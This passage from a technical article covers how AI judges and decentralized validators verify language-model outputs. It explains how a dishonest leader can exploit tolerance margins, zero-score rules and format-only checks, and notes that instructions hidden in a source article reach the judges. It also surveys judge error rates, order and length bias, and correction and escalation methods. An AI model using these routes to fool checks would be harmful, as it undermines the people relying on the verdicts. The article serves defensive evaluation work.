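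The last kind of check suits summaries, because two good summaries of an article may have little in common. The validator loads its own copy of the article and, without writing a summary, asks a judge whether the leader's summary captures the main point, adds nothing that isn't in the source and is two to three sentences long. Any instructions hidden in the article will reach the validators' judges as well as the leader's model.

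For classifications, scores and payments, GenLayer advises validators to work out their own answer instead. Chandak and colleagues' results support this advice, since their strongest judge without a reference erred mostly by accepting wrong answers. A validator's own answer may be wrong, but it gives the validator something to compare the proposal with.

Validators also have to compare failures. In GenLayer's example code, two temporary failures count as agreement, but permanent errors, such as a missing page, count only if their messages are identical. If the leader's language model fails, the validators always disagree, which forces another attempt. A leader can't block a transaction by pretending that a website is down, because validators that load the site will reject the claim.

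### Room for manoeuvre inside a margin

GenLayer's example for prices accepts the leader's figure if it differs from the validator's by at most 2% of the leader's figure. If the validator reads a price of 100 and the leader reports L, the rule is

|L − 100| / L ≤ 0.02

For a price above 100, this gives 0.98 × L ≤ 100, so L can be at most 102.04. For a price below 100, it gives 1.02 × L ≥ 100, so L must be at least 98.04. An honest leader that also reads 100 will report 100, but validators that follow the rule will accept any price from 98.04 to 102.04 from a dishonest one.

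A shift of 2% can decide a transaction. Suppose a loan program sells the borrower's collateral if the price falls below 99. Every validator reads 100, so there should be no sale, but the leader can report 98.50 and trigger one. The two prices are equivalent under the margin, but they lead to different outcomes. To prevent this, each validator can also check that its price and the leader's are on the same side of 99. Honest readings of 98.99 and 99.01 will then fail the check, which may delay a decision but won't let one machine force a sale.

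The denominator also affects how far the leader's report can differ from the validator's reading. Suppose the validator reads a price of 100 and the margin is 50%. Dividing the difference by the leader's figure would allow any report from 66.67 to 200, so a leader could double the price. Dividing by the validator's reading instead would limit reports to between 50 and 150. The validator's reading is the better denominator because the leader can't influence it.

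These shifts can't add up over time, because validators in GenLayer's example load a fresh price for every update, and each report has to be within 2% of the price they just loaded. The shifts could add up if the program compared each price with the last accepted one.

The margin exists because the price can change between the leader's reading and the validators'. If it moves by 3% in that time, the validators will reject an honest leader. If the source keeps a price history, a developer can avoid the problem by requesting the price at a specified minute. All honest machines should then read the same number, so strict equality is enough.

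GenLayer's example has models rate a submission from 0 to 10 and accepts scores within one point of each other. Some margin is reasonable because two models rarely give the same rating. But the margin can't apply between 0 and 1, because only a 0 means the submission is rejected.

| Leader's score | Validator's score | Within one point | With a separate rule for zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 8 | accept | accept |
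| 6 | 8 | reject | reject |
| 0 | 0 | accept | accept |
| 1 | 0 | accept | reject |
| 0 | 1 | accept | reject |

If validators checked only whether scores were within the margin, a leader could give a 1 to a submission that every validator had rejected with a 0, and the program would record a pass. The leader could also reject a submission that every validator had narrowly passed. GenLayer's code therefore requires that if either the leader's or the validator's score is 0, both must be 0.

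The same reasoning applies to every score at which the program's behavior changes. If submissions with at least 7 points earn a payment and all validators give a 6, a leader can give a 7 and release the money. The zero rule doesn't cover this case, so the developer must also require both scores to lead to the same payment decision. If the program uses the score only for this decision, it can compare the decisions and drop the margin.

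These rules also produce more disagreement among honest machines. If a submission is so weak that each model is equally likely to score it 0 or 1, a validator will agree with the leader only half of the time, and the transaction may end undetermined. The network won't determine what happens to such a submission, so the developer should decide in advance.

### Checks that verify only the format

In an example that GenLayer labels as bad, the leader has to classify a document as authentic, suspicious or inconclusive, give a confidence from 0 to 100 and write a summary. The validator checks only that the classification is one of the three allowed words, the confidence is in range and the summary isn't empty. A leader can therefore pass by answering "authentic", 95 and "No problems found" without opening the document.

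A format check accepts every correctly formatted answer, so its J among those answers is 0. Adding validators doesn't help, because they would all apply the same test to the same answer and accept it. The check is useful only for rejecting malformed answers before the comparison.

Developers could easily make this mistake after reading GenLayer's *Calling LLMs*, which recommends that validators check "response structure, validity, and error behavior" rather than require exact equality. "Validity" may be meant to include the content, but the recommendation doesn't mention an independent answer. The page on equivalence is much clearer that a validator must use evidence other than the leader's answer.

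Even a well-written check achieves nothing if the validator's operator skips it and always accepts. GenLayer estimated in January 2026 that skipping the check would make no economic sense if validators were paid 60 to 100 times the cost of running the model, and planned to test the estimate.

Whether a validator earns more by running the model or by always accepting the leader depends on the payment and on how often majorities reject the leader. Suppose running the model costs 1, each validator earns 60 for voting with the majority and nothing otherwise, and honest validators are always in the majority. An honest validator then makes a profit of 59. A validator that always accepts without running the model saves 1 but loses 60 whenever the majority rejects the leader, so it earns more than the honest one if majorities reject fewer than 1 in 60 leaders, or about 1.7%. At a payment of 100,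 the threshold is 1%.

So the more reliable the leaders are, the more tempted validators are to skip checking them. Penalties for voting with the minority would lower the threshold, and GenLayer was still finishing a system of such rewards and penalties when it published the estimate. GenLayer's page on when validators lose stake lists only missed deadlines. A network could also occasionally plant wrong proposals, so that validators who always accept would regularly lose money.

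### Agreement and truth

Validators can all work honestly and still agree on something false. If the sports website prints the wrong score, all five machines will extract it and the vote will be unanimous. Validators may also make the same mistake because they use the same or similar models.

*The Challenges of Semantic Consensus* (2025), an insider's blog post about GenLayer's design, argues that a growing group of validators converges on the majority view of the whole validator population, which may not match reality. Its mathematical model defines a validator's accuracy as the probability of voting with the eventual majority, so a validator that alone notices an error on the website counts as inaccurate.

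The post also argues that secret voting encourages honesty, because validators judging whether the dog in a photo is black, for example, can only use the photo to predict each other's votes. But GenLayer's validators also all see the leader's proposal. If they expect the others to accept it, accepting is the safe vote whatever the photo shows. The argument is stronger when leaders often make mistakes, because validators then expect each other to check.

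The tolerance can also lead honest validators to a false result. In its article on optimistic execution, GenLayer imagines an insurance program that treats "yes, there is a hurricane" and "yes, a hurricane is making landfall" as equivalent, but notes that landfall could be very important. If the policy pays only for landfall, validators could approve a payment for a storm that stayed at sea. An appeal might not help, since the new validators would apply the same tolerance.

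Agreement among machines can also be used to find out which model each one is running. Yuan, Campoy and colleagues (2025), in *Trust, but Verify*, tested this for Gaia, a network whose members promise to run a particular model. They asked three models 20 factual questions, 25 times each, and converted the answers to embeddings. The average distance between two models' answers was 32 to 65 times the scatter within one model's answers.

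Those ratios are misleading because the published formulas average the scatter over the embedding's 1,536 dimensions but sum the distance over them, which inflates the ratio by a factor of about 39 (the square root of 1,536). On a common scale, the distance is about 0.8 to 1.7 times the scatter. Averages over 25 answers may still distinguish the models, but a single answer often won't.

The largest distance was on the question "Who wrote 'Romeo and Juliet'?", which all three models presumably answered correctly. The method evidently responds to how a model words its answers. It may be useful for catching a machine that runs the wrong model, but it can flag a correct answer and miss a mistake that all the machines share.

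### Running the same judge again exactly

Gensyn, a company that builds networks for machine learning, instead removes the variation. *Introducing Judge* describes its Judge system, in which a specified model evaluates answers and other machines can reproduce the evaluations bit for bit. Gensyn argues that judges behind closed commercial services can't offer this, because the provider can change the model without notice.

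The first requirement is that every machine does its arithmetic in the same order. Computers round after each operation, so the order can change the result. *The hidden math bug that makes AI unpredictable* shows that a computer can evaluate (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ as 0 but 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) as 0.1. *Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) describes RepOps, a library that makes different kinds of GPU use the same order.

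The Verde protocol then settles disputes between the machines.

1. Two or more providers run the same model on the same input. If their outputs are identical, there is no dispute.
2. If the outputs differ, each provider sends a referee short fingerprints of its intermediate results. The referee uses them to find the first step at which the providers diverge, and then the first operation within that step.
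3. The referee recomputes this one operation and rejects any provider that got it wrong.

The referee needs about a hundredth of the computing power needed to run the whole model. In Arun and colleagues' tests, running a small Llama model reproducibly took about 60% longer than an ordinary run, so two providers together do roughly 3.2 times the work of a single ordinary run. A cryptographic proof that the model ran correctly would take at least 10,000 times as much computation as the run itself.

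Verde guarantees the correct output if at least one provider is honest, whereas GenLayer needs an honest majority. Verde can do this because a fixed program with a fixed input has only one correct output, so the referee can prove that a provider deviated from it, but two GenLayer validators may disagree even when both have followed the rules.

*Tractable Asymmetric Verification for Large Language Models via Deterministic Replicability* (2025) proposes having a validator regenerate part of an output from the prompt and the preceding text, then check that the two versions match exactly. The validator can check a few randomly chosen segments instead of the whole output. The match is exact only if the validator uses the same random seed, software and type of GPU that produced the original.

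The judge's verdict can still be wrong. If a judge wrongly accepts an answer, every honest provider will reproduce the error, and Verde will confirm it. In Gensyn's first demonstration, models bet on the answer to a reasoning problem as evidence is released step by step, and Judge's decision settles the bets. If Judge gets the problem wrong, the models that bet on its wrong answer win, even though anyone can verify that the procedure was followed.

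| | GenLayer | Judge with Verde |
|---|---|---|
| What has to match | the result, within a tolerance | every bit of the output |
| Which model runs | each operator can choose | all providers run the same one |
| What the protocol needs | an honest majority | one honest provider |
| What can still go wrong | the majority is mistaken, or the leader exploits the tolerance | the judge is mistaken |

Reproducibility makes a judge's errors easier to study. Nobody can replace the judge with another version without being noticed, so error rates that a developer measures on labelled answers stay valid for similar answers. The drawback is that anyone with a copy of the model can search in advance for wrong answers that it will accept. This search is harder against GenLayer's mixture of models, but the mixture's error rates can change whenever operators switch models or edit their prompts.

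### Error rates in deployed networks

There is no known independent measurement of how often validators in a deployed network accept wrong results or reject correct ones. In a January 2026 post, GenLayer described plans for such tests on Bradbury, its test network, but gave no results. The planned tests included transactions with a known correct outcome, copies of real programs running in parallel, and experiments on the effect of validators using similar models. When Bradbury launched, Stakely's *GenLayer launches Bradbury, its new testnet for testing AI within blockchain consensus* (2026) still described it as a place to find out how the network behaves.

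The lack of figures matters more as people plan to rely on these verdicts. In July 2026, 27 companies led by the GenLayer Foundation launched Internet Court, an open standard for resolving disputes between AI agents that trade on behalf of people or businesses (*GenLayer, 26 companies launch Internet Court for AI agent disputes*, The Sociable, 2026).

A network's voting records show how often validators disagree and how often an appeal overturns a result, but they can't show how often validators accept a wrong result, because a wrong result that everyone accepted looks the same as a correct one. Measuring this false acceptance rate requires proposals that are known to be wrong. Testers could have leaders report a price just inside the margin, name the wrong winner of a match or add one invented fact to a summary, and count how often the majority accepts. They would also need correct proposals,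 to see how many the validators reject and how many transactions end undetermined. Separate figures for each kind of tolerance would be the most useful, because a network that reliably catches a wrong football score may still miss an invented fact in a summary.

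## Lenient judges and the choice of strictness

A judge is *lenient* if it accepts differences that the stated tolerance forbids. If the tolerance for Everest's height is one metre either side of 8,849 metres, a judge that accepts 8,800 metres is lenient. If the tolerance is 2%, the same verdict is correct, and anyone who finds it too loose disagrees with the tolerance.

A lenient judge may need clearer instructions or a stronger model, or the developer can move the comparison it gets wrong into code. If the tolerance is too wide, the developer has to change the rule, because a better judge will only apply the same rule more faithfully. This applies to the checker in Xin's audit that accepted 10,001 for 10,000, which its margin allowed, and to a checker in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) that accepts any number within a set relative error of the right one.

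Narrowing the tolerance to make up for a lenient judge is also risky, because correct answers may fail and the judge may not respond as intended, as Pall found when changing the margin in a judge's prompt.

A developer can distinguish a lenient judge from a tolerance that is too wide by showing a careful person the wrongly accepted answer and the written tolerance. If the person would reject the answer under that tolerance, the judge was lenient. If the person would have to accept it, the tolerance is too wide. If the person can't decide, perhaps because the tolerance only requires numbers to match "when rounded appropriately", the developer has to make it more precise before measuring any judge's error rate.

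### Error rates in both directions

Judges more often err by accepting wrong answers, but some err mainly by rejecting correct ones. The rates below are for ordinary answers, not ones written to deceive the judge. Gupta and Joshi collected the figures for MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, from Cai, Wang and colleagues' *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (2025). Gupta and Joshi also list the figures for the rubric judge, which decides whether an answer meets each item on a list of criteria. The three reward models, which are trained to score answers, come from El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues' *Noise-corrected GRPO* (2025).

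| Checker | Task | False acceptance | False rejection | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based checker | MATH-500 | 0% | 10.4% | 0.90 |
| Language-model judge | MATH-500 | 33.6% | 16.2% | 0.50 |
| Weak rubric judge | medical answers | 10.3% | 6.8% | 0.83 |
| Weak rubric judge | science answers | 19.8% | 4.4% | 0.76 |
| AceMath-7B-RM | school arithmetic | 2.0% | 39.2% | 0.59 |
| Llama3.1-8B-ORM | school arithmetic | 21.6% | 32.4% | 0.46 |
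| RM-Mistral-7B | programming | 53% | 23.3% | 0.24 |

AceMath-7B-RM is the clearest exception to the general leniency. However, its low false acceptance rate may understate how often it would accept a model's natural mistakes, because El Mansouri and colleagues made the wrong answers by changing numbers in correct ones, and such changes may be easier to spot. They also used a cut-off to turn the reward model's continuous scores into verdicts. A lower cut-off would have accepted more correct and wrong answers, so the balance between the two error rates depends partly on the cut-off they chose.

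Judges can be much more lenient when they have no reference answer. In *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards* (2026), a language model checking olympiad answers like those it produces itself rejected few correct answers but flagged only 9% to 13% of the wrong ones, a false acceptance rate of 87% to 91%. Its J was therefore at most 0.13.

The rate also depends on whose answers the judge sees. In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) had 15 models answer the same problems and judge one another's answers without a reference answer. Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong mathematics answers from Llama-3.1-8B, a weak model, but only 17% of those from the much stronger Qwen3-32B. They made this comparison on problems that every model had got wrong at least once, so the gap did not arise simply because the two models failed on different problems.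 Their explanation is that weak models contradict themselves or make other visible slips, while a strong model that overlooks a case at the start often reasons consistently from there to a wrong answer.

Hard problems instead made judges reject correct answers. Judges rejected 49.0% of correct answers in the hardest quarter of problems, compared with 0.6% in the easiest quarter, according to Gupta and Joshi's summary. The judges tended to solve the problem themselves and compare the answers, and their own solutions to hard problems were often wrong. Zhou and colleagues found such a mistake in 39.1% of the false rejections on hard problems.

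Rule-based checkers also do worse as models improve, but they err by being too strict. *Pitfalls of Rule- and Model-based Verifiers* (2025) reports that they reject more correct answers from stronger models. Developers who use either kind of checker should therefore measure its error rates again when they switch to a newer model.

### Checking a colleague's calculation

Most of these figures come from older models, and few of the studies told the judge exactly how close a number had to be. Nusrat specified this in an October 2026 test of 12 models on the hospital-physics calculations whose margins range from 0.5% to 2%.

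In each case, the model judges whether a fictional colleague's calculation is correct. Half of the cases contain one planted error, such as a missing correction or a transposed digit, and the later steps carry it forward as they would on a real worksheet. Every planted error moves the final result outside the margin stated in the prompt, so a model that accepts such a calculation is lenient by definition, whatever the reason.

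Nusrat presented every case in two forms. One showed the colleague's whole worksheet, with each formula and intermediate result, and the other showed only the final number. Each form had 150 correct and 150 wrong cases, or 75 of each for the two most expensive models. The models had no calculation tools. In the table, "caught" is the percentage of planted errors that the model judged incorrect, and "false alarms" is the percentage of correct calculations that it judged incorrect.

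| Model | Own calculations correct | Worksheet: caught | false alarms | J | Result only: caught | false alarms | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 100.0% | 100 | 1 | 0.99 | 97 | 0 | 0.97 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 99.7% | 99 | 0 | 0.99 | 97 | 0 | 0.97 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 99.5% | 100 | 1 | 0.99 | 100 | 2 | 0.98 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 99.3% | 99 | 1 | 0.97 | 99 | 4 | 0.95 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 93.7% | 99 | 2 | 0.97 | 99 | 11 | 0.88 |
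| GPT-6 Luna | 93.5% | 90 | 3 | 0.87 | 95 | 12 | 0.83 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 90.0% | 100 | 0 | 1.00 | 97 | 1 | 0.96 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 89.0% | 95 | 42 | 0.53 | 92 | 36 | 0.56 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 85.7% | 83 | 5 | 0.79 | 97 | 25 | 0.72 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 84.8% | 96 | 67 | 0.29 | 90 | 85 | 0.05 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 76.5% | 82 | 5 | 0.77 | 96 | 39 | 0.57 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 33.3% | 69 | 61 | 0.09 | 95 | 71 | 0.24 |

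Five models caught nearly everything with few false alarms. One of them, Claude Fable 5.1, had a lower calculation score, mainly because its provider's filter blocked some responses and others broke off early. It got 98.5% of the completed calculations right.

However, the planted errors were mostly large. In 85% of the wrong cases the final result was off by at least 5%, and in 55% by more than 20%. Nusrat calculated that a checker that did no arithmetic and only flagged unusually high or low results would have caught 37% of the errors, with 5% false alarms. High scores on this test are weak evidence that a model would notice an error just outside the margin.

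Seeing the worksheet changed how strict some models were. With the worksheet, gpt-oss-20b missed 18% of the errors and raised few false alarms. With only the result, it missed 4% but flagged 39% of the correct calculations. Its J fell from 0.77 to 0.57, so it became stricter but no better at telling right from wrong. Most of the other weaker models also raised more false alarms without the worksheet, probably because they had to rely on their own calculation. Claude Sonnet 5.5, GPT-6 Luna and gpt-oss-120b proposed replacing the correct number with a wrong one in all 71 of their false alarms on results.

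False alarms matter even more when errors are rare. Suppose 100 of 10,000 calculations are wrong. At its result-only rates, Claude Sonnet 5.5 would catch about 99 of them but also flag about 1,060 correct ones, so about 9% of its alarms would be real. For the five strongest checkers, that share would be between 20% and 100%. The range is wide because a few more false alarms in 150 cases would change the share a great deal.

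### An error some models avoid but don't catch

One case in the main test left out a correction for distance that is needed when the treatment beam rotates around the patient. Four of the ten models that saw this case as a bare result failed to flag it. Nusrat then tested this error separately with 20 sets of numbers and six models. Each model did the 20 calculations itself and checked a correct and a wrong version of each, with each version presented both as a worksheet and as a bare result. Leaving out the correction always moves the result outside the margin.

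GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 4 Argon did all 20 calculations correctly and caught every wrong worksheet and every wrong result. The other four models failed in different ways.

- Claude Opus 5.5 also did all 20 calculations correctly and caught all the wrong worksheets, but it accepted 6 of the 20 wrong results and flagged 6 correct ones. It sometimes dropped the correction when it recalculated a colleague's number.
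- GPT-6 Luna applied the correction in 17 of its own 20 calculations, yet accepted 16 of the 20 worksheets that left it out.
- Claude Sonnet 5.5 left out the correction in all of its own calculations. It accepted 17 wrong worksheets and all 20 wrong results, and it flagged 19 of the 20 correct results.
- The open-weight model gpt-oss-120b accepted 18 wrong worksheets.

These failures need different remedies. Claude Sonnet 5.5 sometimes wrote that the correction was unnecessary, which is true of some machines but not those in the cases. A prompt that states the correction might fix this. GPT-6 Luna had evidently learned the correction but seldom detected when it was missing from a worksheet whose arithmetic was otherwise consistent. It might do better if it had to calculate the answer before seeing the worksheet, although Claude Opus 5.5's errors show that recalculating isn't always enough.

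Nusrat chose this error after seeing the main results, so the test shows that such failures happen but not how often. It also shows that a developer can't infer how well a model checks a calculation from how well it performs one. A model could also have caught the flawed worksheets by noticing that the step that computes the correction was missing, which it couldn't do with the bare results.

### What leniency does to a score

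A lenient judge raises the scores of weak models most, because they produce the most wrong answers for it to accept. With the MATH-500 judge's error rates, the reported accuracy is 0.336 plus 0.502 times the true accuracy. The rule-based checker accepted no wrong answers on the same problems, so its reported accuracy is 0.896 times the true accuracy.

| True accuracy | Judge reports | Rule-based checker reports |
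|---|---|---|
| 20% | 44% | 18% |
| 50% | 59% | 45% |
| 90% | 79% | 81% |

A model that got everything wrong would score 34% with this judge, and a perfect one would score 84%. True accuracy differs by 70 points between the first and last rows, but the judge's scores differ by only 35. At a true accuracy of 90%, the two checkers give almost the same score, although the judge accepts a third of the wrong answers and the rules accept none.

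All of this assumes that the judge is equally lenient toward every model, which Zhou and colleagues' results suggest is false. Suppose two models are both right 60% of the time and the judge accepts 95% of the correct answers from each. If it also accepts 32% of the first model's wrong answers and 83% of the second's, as Qwen2.5-72B did with the weak and the strong model, their measured accuracies will be 70% and 90%, only because the second model's mistakes are more convincing.

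### Recovering the true accuracy

If a developer knows the error rates, rearranging the relation from Lee and colleagues recovers the true accuracy:

true accuracy = (reported accuracy − false acceptance rate) / J

A score of 58.7% from the MATH-500 judge becomes (0.587 − 0.336) / 0.502 = 50%. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) traces the formula to Rogan and Gladen, who published it in 1978 to estimate how common a condition is from the results of an imperfect test.

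The formula follows from counting the accepted answers. The judge accepts correct answers at a rate of 1 minus the false rejection rate, and wrong answers at the false acceptance rate. The reported accuracy is the sum of these two rates, weighted by the shares of correct and wrong answers. Solving for the share of correct answers gives the formula.

It requires J to be nonzero, because otherwise the judge's verdicts give no information about the true accuracy. It also assumes that the human labels used to estimate the error rates are right and that the labelled answers are a separate sample from the answers being scored. The assumption most likely to fail is that the judge makes errors at the same rates on both samples.

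In the example of the two equally good models, a developer might estimate the rates on the first model's answers and apply them to the second. The correction would turn the second model's 90% into (0.902 − 0.32) / 0.63 = 92%, even further from the true 60%. A result below 0% or above 100% is a sign that the rates may not fit, but a result of 92% gives no such sign.

Fiedler shows that the effect of slightly wrong error rates grows in proportion to 1/J, and the variance of the corrected score in proportion to 1/J². If J halves, a developer therefore needs about four times as many labels for the same precision. El Mansouri and colleagues estimated each arithmetic reward model's error rates from 747 correct and 747 wrong answers. Their theory guarantees, with 95% confidence, only that the estimate of J is within 0.108 of the true value, a margin equal to 18% of J for AceMath-7B-RM. This is a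 worst-case bound, and an ordinary statistical estimate of the error is less than half as large.

Estimating the judge's error rates separately for different kinds of answer relaxes the assumption that they are equal. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) builds these rates into the estimate of accuracy and allows them to vary between groups of outputs. Each group then needs enough labels of its own.

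A judge can also save only a limited amount of labelling. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2025), in *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier*, prove that if the judge is no more accurate than the model it evaluates, no correction can reduce the number of human labels needed by more than half. If measuring the model's accuracy precisely enough takes 1,000 labels without a judge, it takes at least 500 with one. The savings in their experiments were even smaller. This limit often applies to evaluations of the newest models, which may be better than any available judge.

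A judge that is more accurate than the model may still save few labels. Even with unlimited judged answers, the fraction of labels saved is at most the square of the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the truth. For the MATH-500 judge and a model with a true accuracy of 50%, this limit is 0.26, so about 740 of the 1,000 labels are still needed.

### How sure to be before accepting

A corrected score describes the average and does not change any individual verdict. A validator deciding whether to release a payment has to accept or reject a particular answer, and the right choice depends on how much harm a wrong acceptance or a wrong rejection would do.

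Let p be the probability that the candidate is equivalent to the correct answer, A the cost of a false acceptance and R the cost of a false rejection. Accepting has an expected cost of (1 − p) × A, and rejecting has an expected cost of p × R. Accepting is at least as good when

(1 − p) × A ≤ p × R, that is, when p ≥ A / (A + R)

If a false acceptance and a false rejection are equally bad, the checker should accept an output when the probability that it is equivalent is at least 0.5. If a false acceptance is nine times as bad as a false rejection, the threshold is 9 / (9 + 1) = 0.9, and if it is 99 times as bad, the threshold is 0.99. If a false rejection is worse, the threshold is below 0.5.

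This probability depends on both the judge's verdict and how many of the candidates are correct, as the MATH-500 judge's error rates show.

| Share of answers that are correct | Probability correct if the judge accepts | Probability correct if the judge rejects |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.38 | 0.06 |
| 50% | 0.71 | 0.20 |
| 90% | 0.96 | 0.69 |

With a threshold of 0.9, the program should follow this judge's acceptances only when about 78% or more of the answers are correct. When half are correct, an accepted answer has a 29% chance of being wrong, so the program needs a better judge or a second check.

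If wrongly accepting an answer is as bad as wrongly rejecting one, the judge is useful only in the middle row. In the top row most accepted answers are still wrong, and in the bottom row most rejected answers are right. A program that accepted every answer in the bottom row would be wrong about 10% of them, while one that followed the judge would be wrong about roughly 18%.

If the judge gives a score as well as a verdict, the developer can make the judge stricter by raising the cut-off. This lowers the false acceptance rate and raises the false rejection rate, so it helps only if the avoided false acceptances matter more than the added false rejections. The score may also overstate the probability that the verdict is right. *Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2024) asked models which of two outputs people would prefer and found that the models were overconfident. GPT-4-turbo agreed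 with people on 72.4% of pairs in one dataset, and its stated or calculated confidence was off by about 22 points on average. A cut-off of 0.9 on such a score can correspond to a much lower probability of being right, so the developer has to set the cut-off using labelled examples.

### Abstaining and asking a person

A checker can also abstain and pass the case to a stronger model or a person, and the same expected-loss calculation shows when this is worthwhile. Suppose a false acceptance has a loss of 9, a false rejection has a loss of 1, and asking a person who is always right has a loss of 0.3 per case. Let p be the probability that the output is equivalent. Accepting has a lower expected loss than asking when 9 × (1 − p) is below 0.3, which means p is above about 0.97. Rejecting has a lower expected loss than asking when p is below 0.3. Cases in between should go to the person. If asking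 had a loss above 0.9, the checker should never ask, because the expected loss of deciding without help is at most 0.9, reached at the threshold of p = 0.9.

Jung and colleagues provide a way to choose the cut-off that guarantees a limit on how often the judge disagrees with people. The user sets this limit, such as 10%, and an acceptable chance that the guarantee fails, which is also 10% in their experiments.

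1. Collect a few hundred cases that people have labelled, and record the judge's verdict and confidence for each.
2. Start with a very high cut-off, such as 0.999, and count how often the judge disagrees with the human majority among the cases above it.
3. Calculate an upper limit on the true rate of disagreement that allows for the small number of cases.
4. Lower the cut-off step by step, and stop before this upper limit exceeds the acceptable rate.

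For example, with 100 cases above the cut-off, the judge may disagree with people on at most 5. Six disagreements would still be under 10%, but a judge whose true disagreement rate is above 10% could too easily produce so few.

The guarantee holds for any measure of confidence, but a poor measure makes the judge abstain more often. Jung and colleagues therefore show the judge a few preferences from each of five annotators, ask it to predict each annotator's choice, and average the predictions. This reduced GPT-4-turbo's average confidence error from about 22 points to 9.5. To save money, they ask a small model first and use a stronger one only when the small model's confidence is too low.

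They tested this on pairs of summaries, with a target of 90% agreement, and repeated the experiment 1,000 times with different labelled cases. The models date from 2023 and 2024.

| Method | Pairs judged | Runs that reached 90% agreement |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-turbo judges everything | 100% | 0% |
| GPT-4-turbo judges when its own confidence is at least 0.9 | 89.6% | 42.0% |
| Three models in sequence, with calibrated cut-offs | 55.7% | 90.8% |

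The calibrated method reached its target about as often as guaranteed, but it left 44.3% of the pairs undecided. If people judged these, they would make 4,430 decisions for every 10,000 pairs. A lower target requires far fewer human decisions. On conversations with chatbots, the method judged 79.1% of the pairs with over 80% agreement, and the two cheaper models made most of those judgments.

A developer has to adapt the method to check equivalence, because Jung and colleagues tested preferences between two outputs and their guarantee covers all kinds of disagreement together. If false acceptances are the more serious mistake, the developer should calibrate the cut-off on accepted answers only, counting how many of them people consider non-equivalent. The guarantee covers agreement with people, not truth, and applies only to cases like the labelled ones. It can fail if a stronger answering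 model makes more convincing mistakes.

Escalation by confidence also can't catch mistakes that the judge makes with high confidence. If a judge wrongly treats a correction as unnecessary, it may confidently accept every answer that leaves the correction out, and none of those answers will reach a person. The developer should therefore also send people a random sample of the accepted answers, with the judge's verdict hidden so that it doesn't sway them. Even a small sample can reveal a frequent error. If 5% of the accepted answers are wrong, a random sample of 60 will include at least one wrong answer about 95% of the time.

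## Biased judges and panels that err together

A judge is *biased* if its errors depend on something irrelevant to whether the answers are equivalent, such as which answer comes first in the prompt. Leniency is a different fault, because a lenient judge may accept too many answers regardless of such features. Even a judge with low error rates can be biased, and it can then give different scores to two models that are right equally often.

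A tester can detect bias without knowing the correct answers by changing one property of the prompt, keeping its meaning the same, and comparing the verdicts. If the verdicts differ, at least one is wrong. Some verdicts change by chance, so the tester should also repeat the unchanged prompt to see how often that happens.

Most published measurements come from judges that choose the better of two answers, not judges that decide whether two answers are equivalent. The same tests work for equivalence, but the rates could be quite different.

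### Order of presentation

To test for order bias, a tester shows the judge the same two answers twice, swapping their positions the second time. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) described GPT-4 reversing its verdict after such a swap. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026), Zarei, Chang and colleagues had four judges compare summaries of 200 Guardian science articles and required them to pick a winner. On 24% to 53% of the pairs, depending on the judge and the prompt layout, the judges contradicted themselves by picking the same position both times. They usually favoured the summary next to the article, which was the first one if the article came before the summaries and the second if it came after.

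In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) found that four families of open-weight models from 2024 reversed their verdicts on 55.4% of pairs when the order of the answers was swapped. They also show why chance alone can't explain the highest rates. If a judge picks the answer it prefers with probability p each time, independently, its two verdicts conflict with probability 2p(1 − p), which is at most 0.5. Google's Gemma 2 reversed itself on 78.8% of pairs. That rate fits a judge that picks the first answer about 88% of the time, whatever the answers contain.

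Some newer models have the same problem. *BayesJudge* (2026) lists 908 pairs of summaries on which the order affected the verdict of Claude Haiku 4.5. The model picked whichever summary came second in both orders on 794 of these pairs, and whichever came first on only one. DeepSeek V4 Flash had a much weaker preference for the second position, picking the second summary in both orders on 68 pairs and the first on 38.

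Order mattered when the five judges in *Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026), all from 2024 and 2025, compared different answers. GPT-4o called 4% of pairs a tie when it saw them in one order, and the share rose to 21% when Soumik ran both orders and counted every conflict as a tie. *Judging the Judges* also reports almost no order bias, which seems to contradict these results, but that finding comes from a test that put the same text in both positions and let the judge declare a tie. The test could only detect a judge that prefers a position when there is nothing to compare.

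Running both orders exposes conflicting verdicts, but the developer still has to decide how to handle them. Counting them as ties lowered Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy from 83.5% to 76.0% on a benchmark where one answer is always clearly better, because some of the discarded verdicts were right. It is safer to treat a conflict as undecided and pass the case to a stronger check. Zarei and colleagues reduced the number of conflicts by 44% to 65% when they let judges call two summaries equal and had them reflect on each criterion separately.

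Swapping the two answers is a fair test of an equivalence judge only if the tolerance is symmetric. If the candidate has to be equivalent to or better than the reference, a good judge may change its verdict after the swap.

### Length and formatting

To test for length bias, Soumik had a model expand 50 short answers without adding new facts. Another 50 pairs presented the same content in plain prose and in markdown with headings and bullet points. In the table, a score of 0 means the judge had no preference, and 1 means it always chose the longer or formatted version.

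| Judge | Prefers longer | Prefers longer, with a more elaborate prompt | Prefers markdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.44 | 0.56 | 0.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.40 | 0.32 | 0.76 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.24 | 0.36 | 0.72 |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | 0.28 | 0.10 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | 0.14 | 0.68 |

The elaborate prompt included instructions to reason step by step and score answers on five criteria. With both orders combined, it raised Claude Sonnet 4's agreement with people on ordinary chatbot answers from 58.0% to 69.5%, the largest gain Soumik reports for that model. But it also changed the model's slight preference for short answers into a slight preference for long ones. Developers who change a prompt to fix one fault should therefore rerun the tests for other faults.

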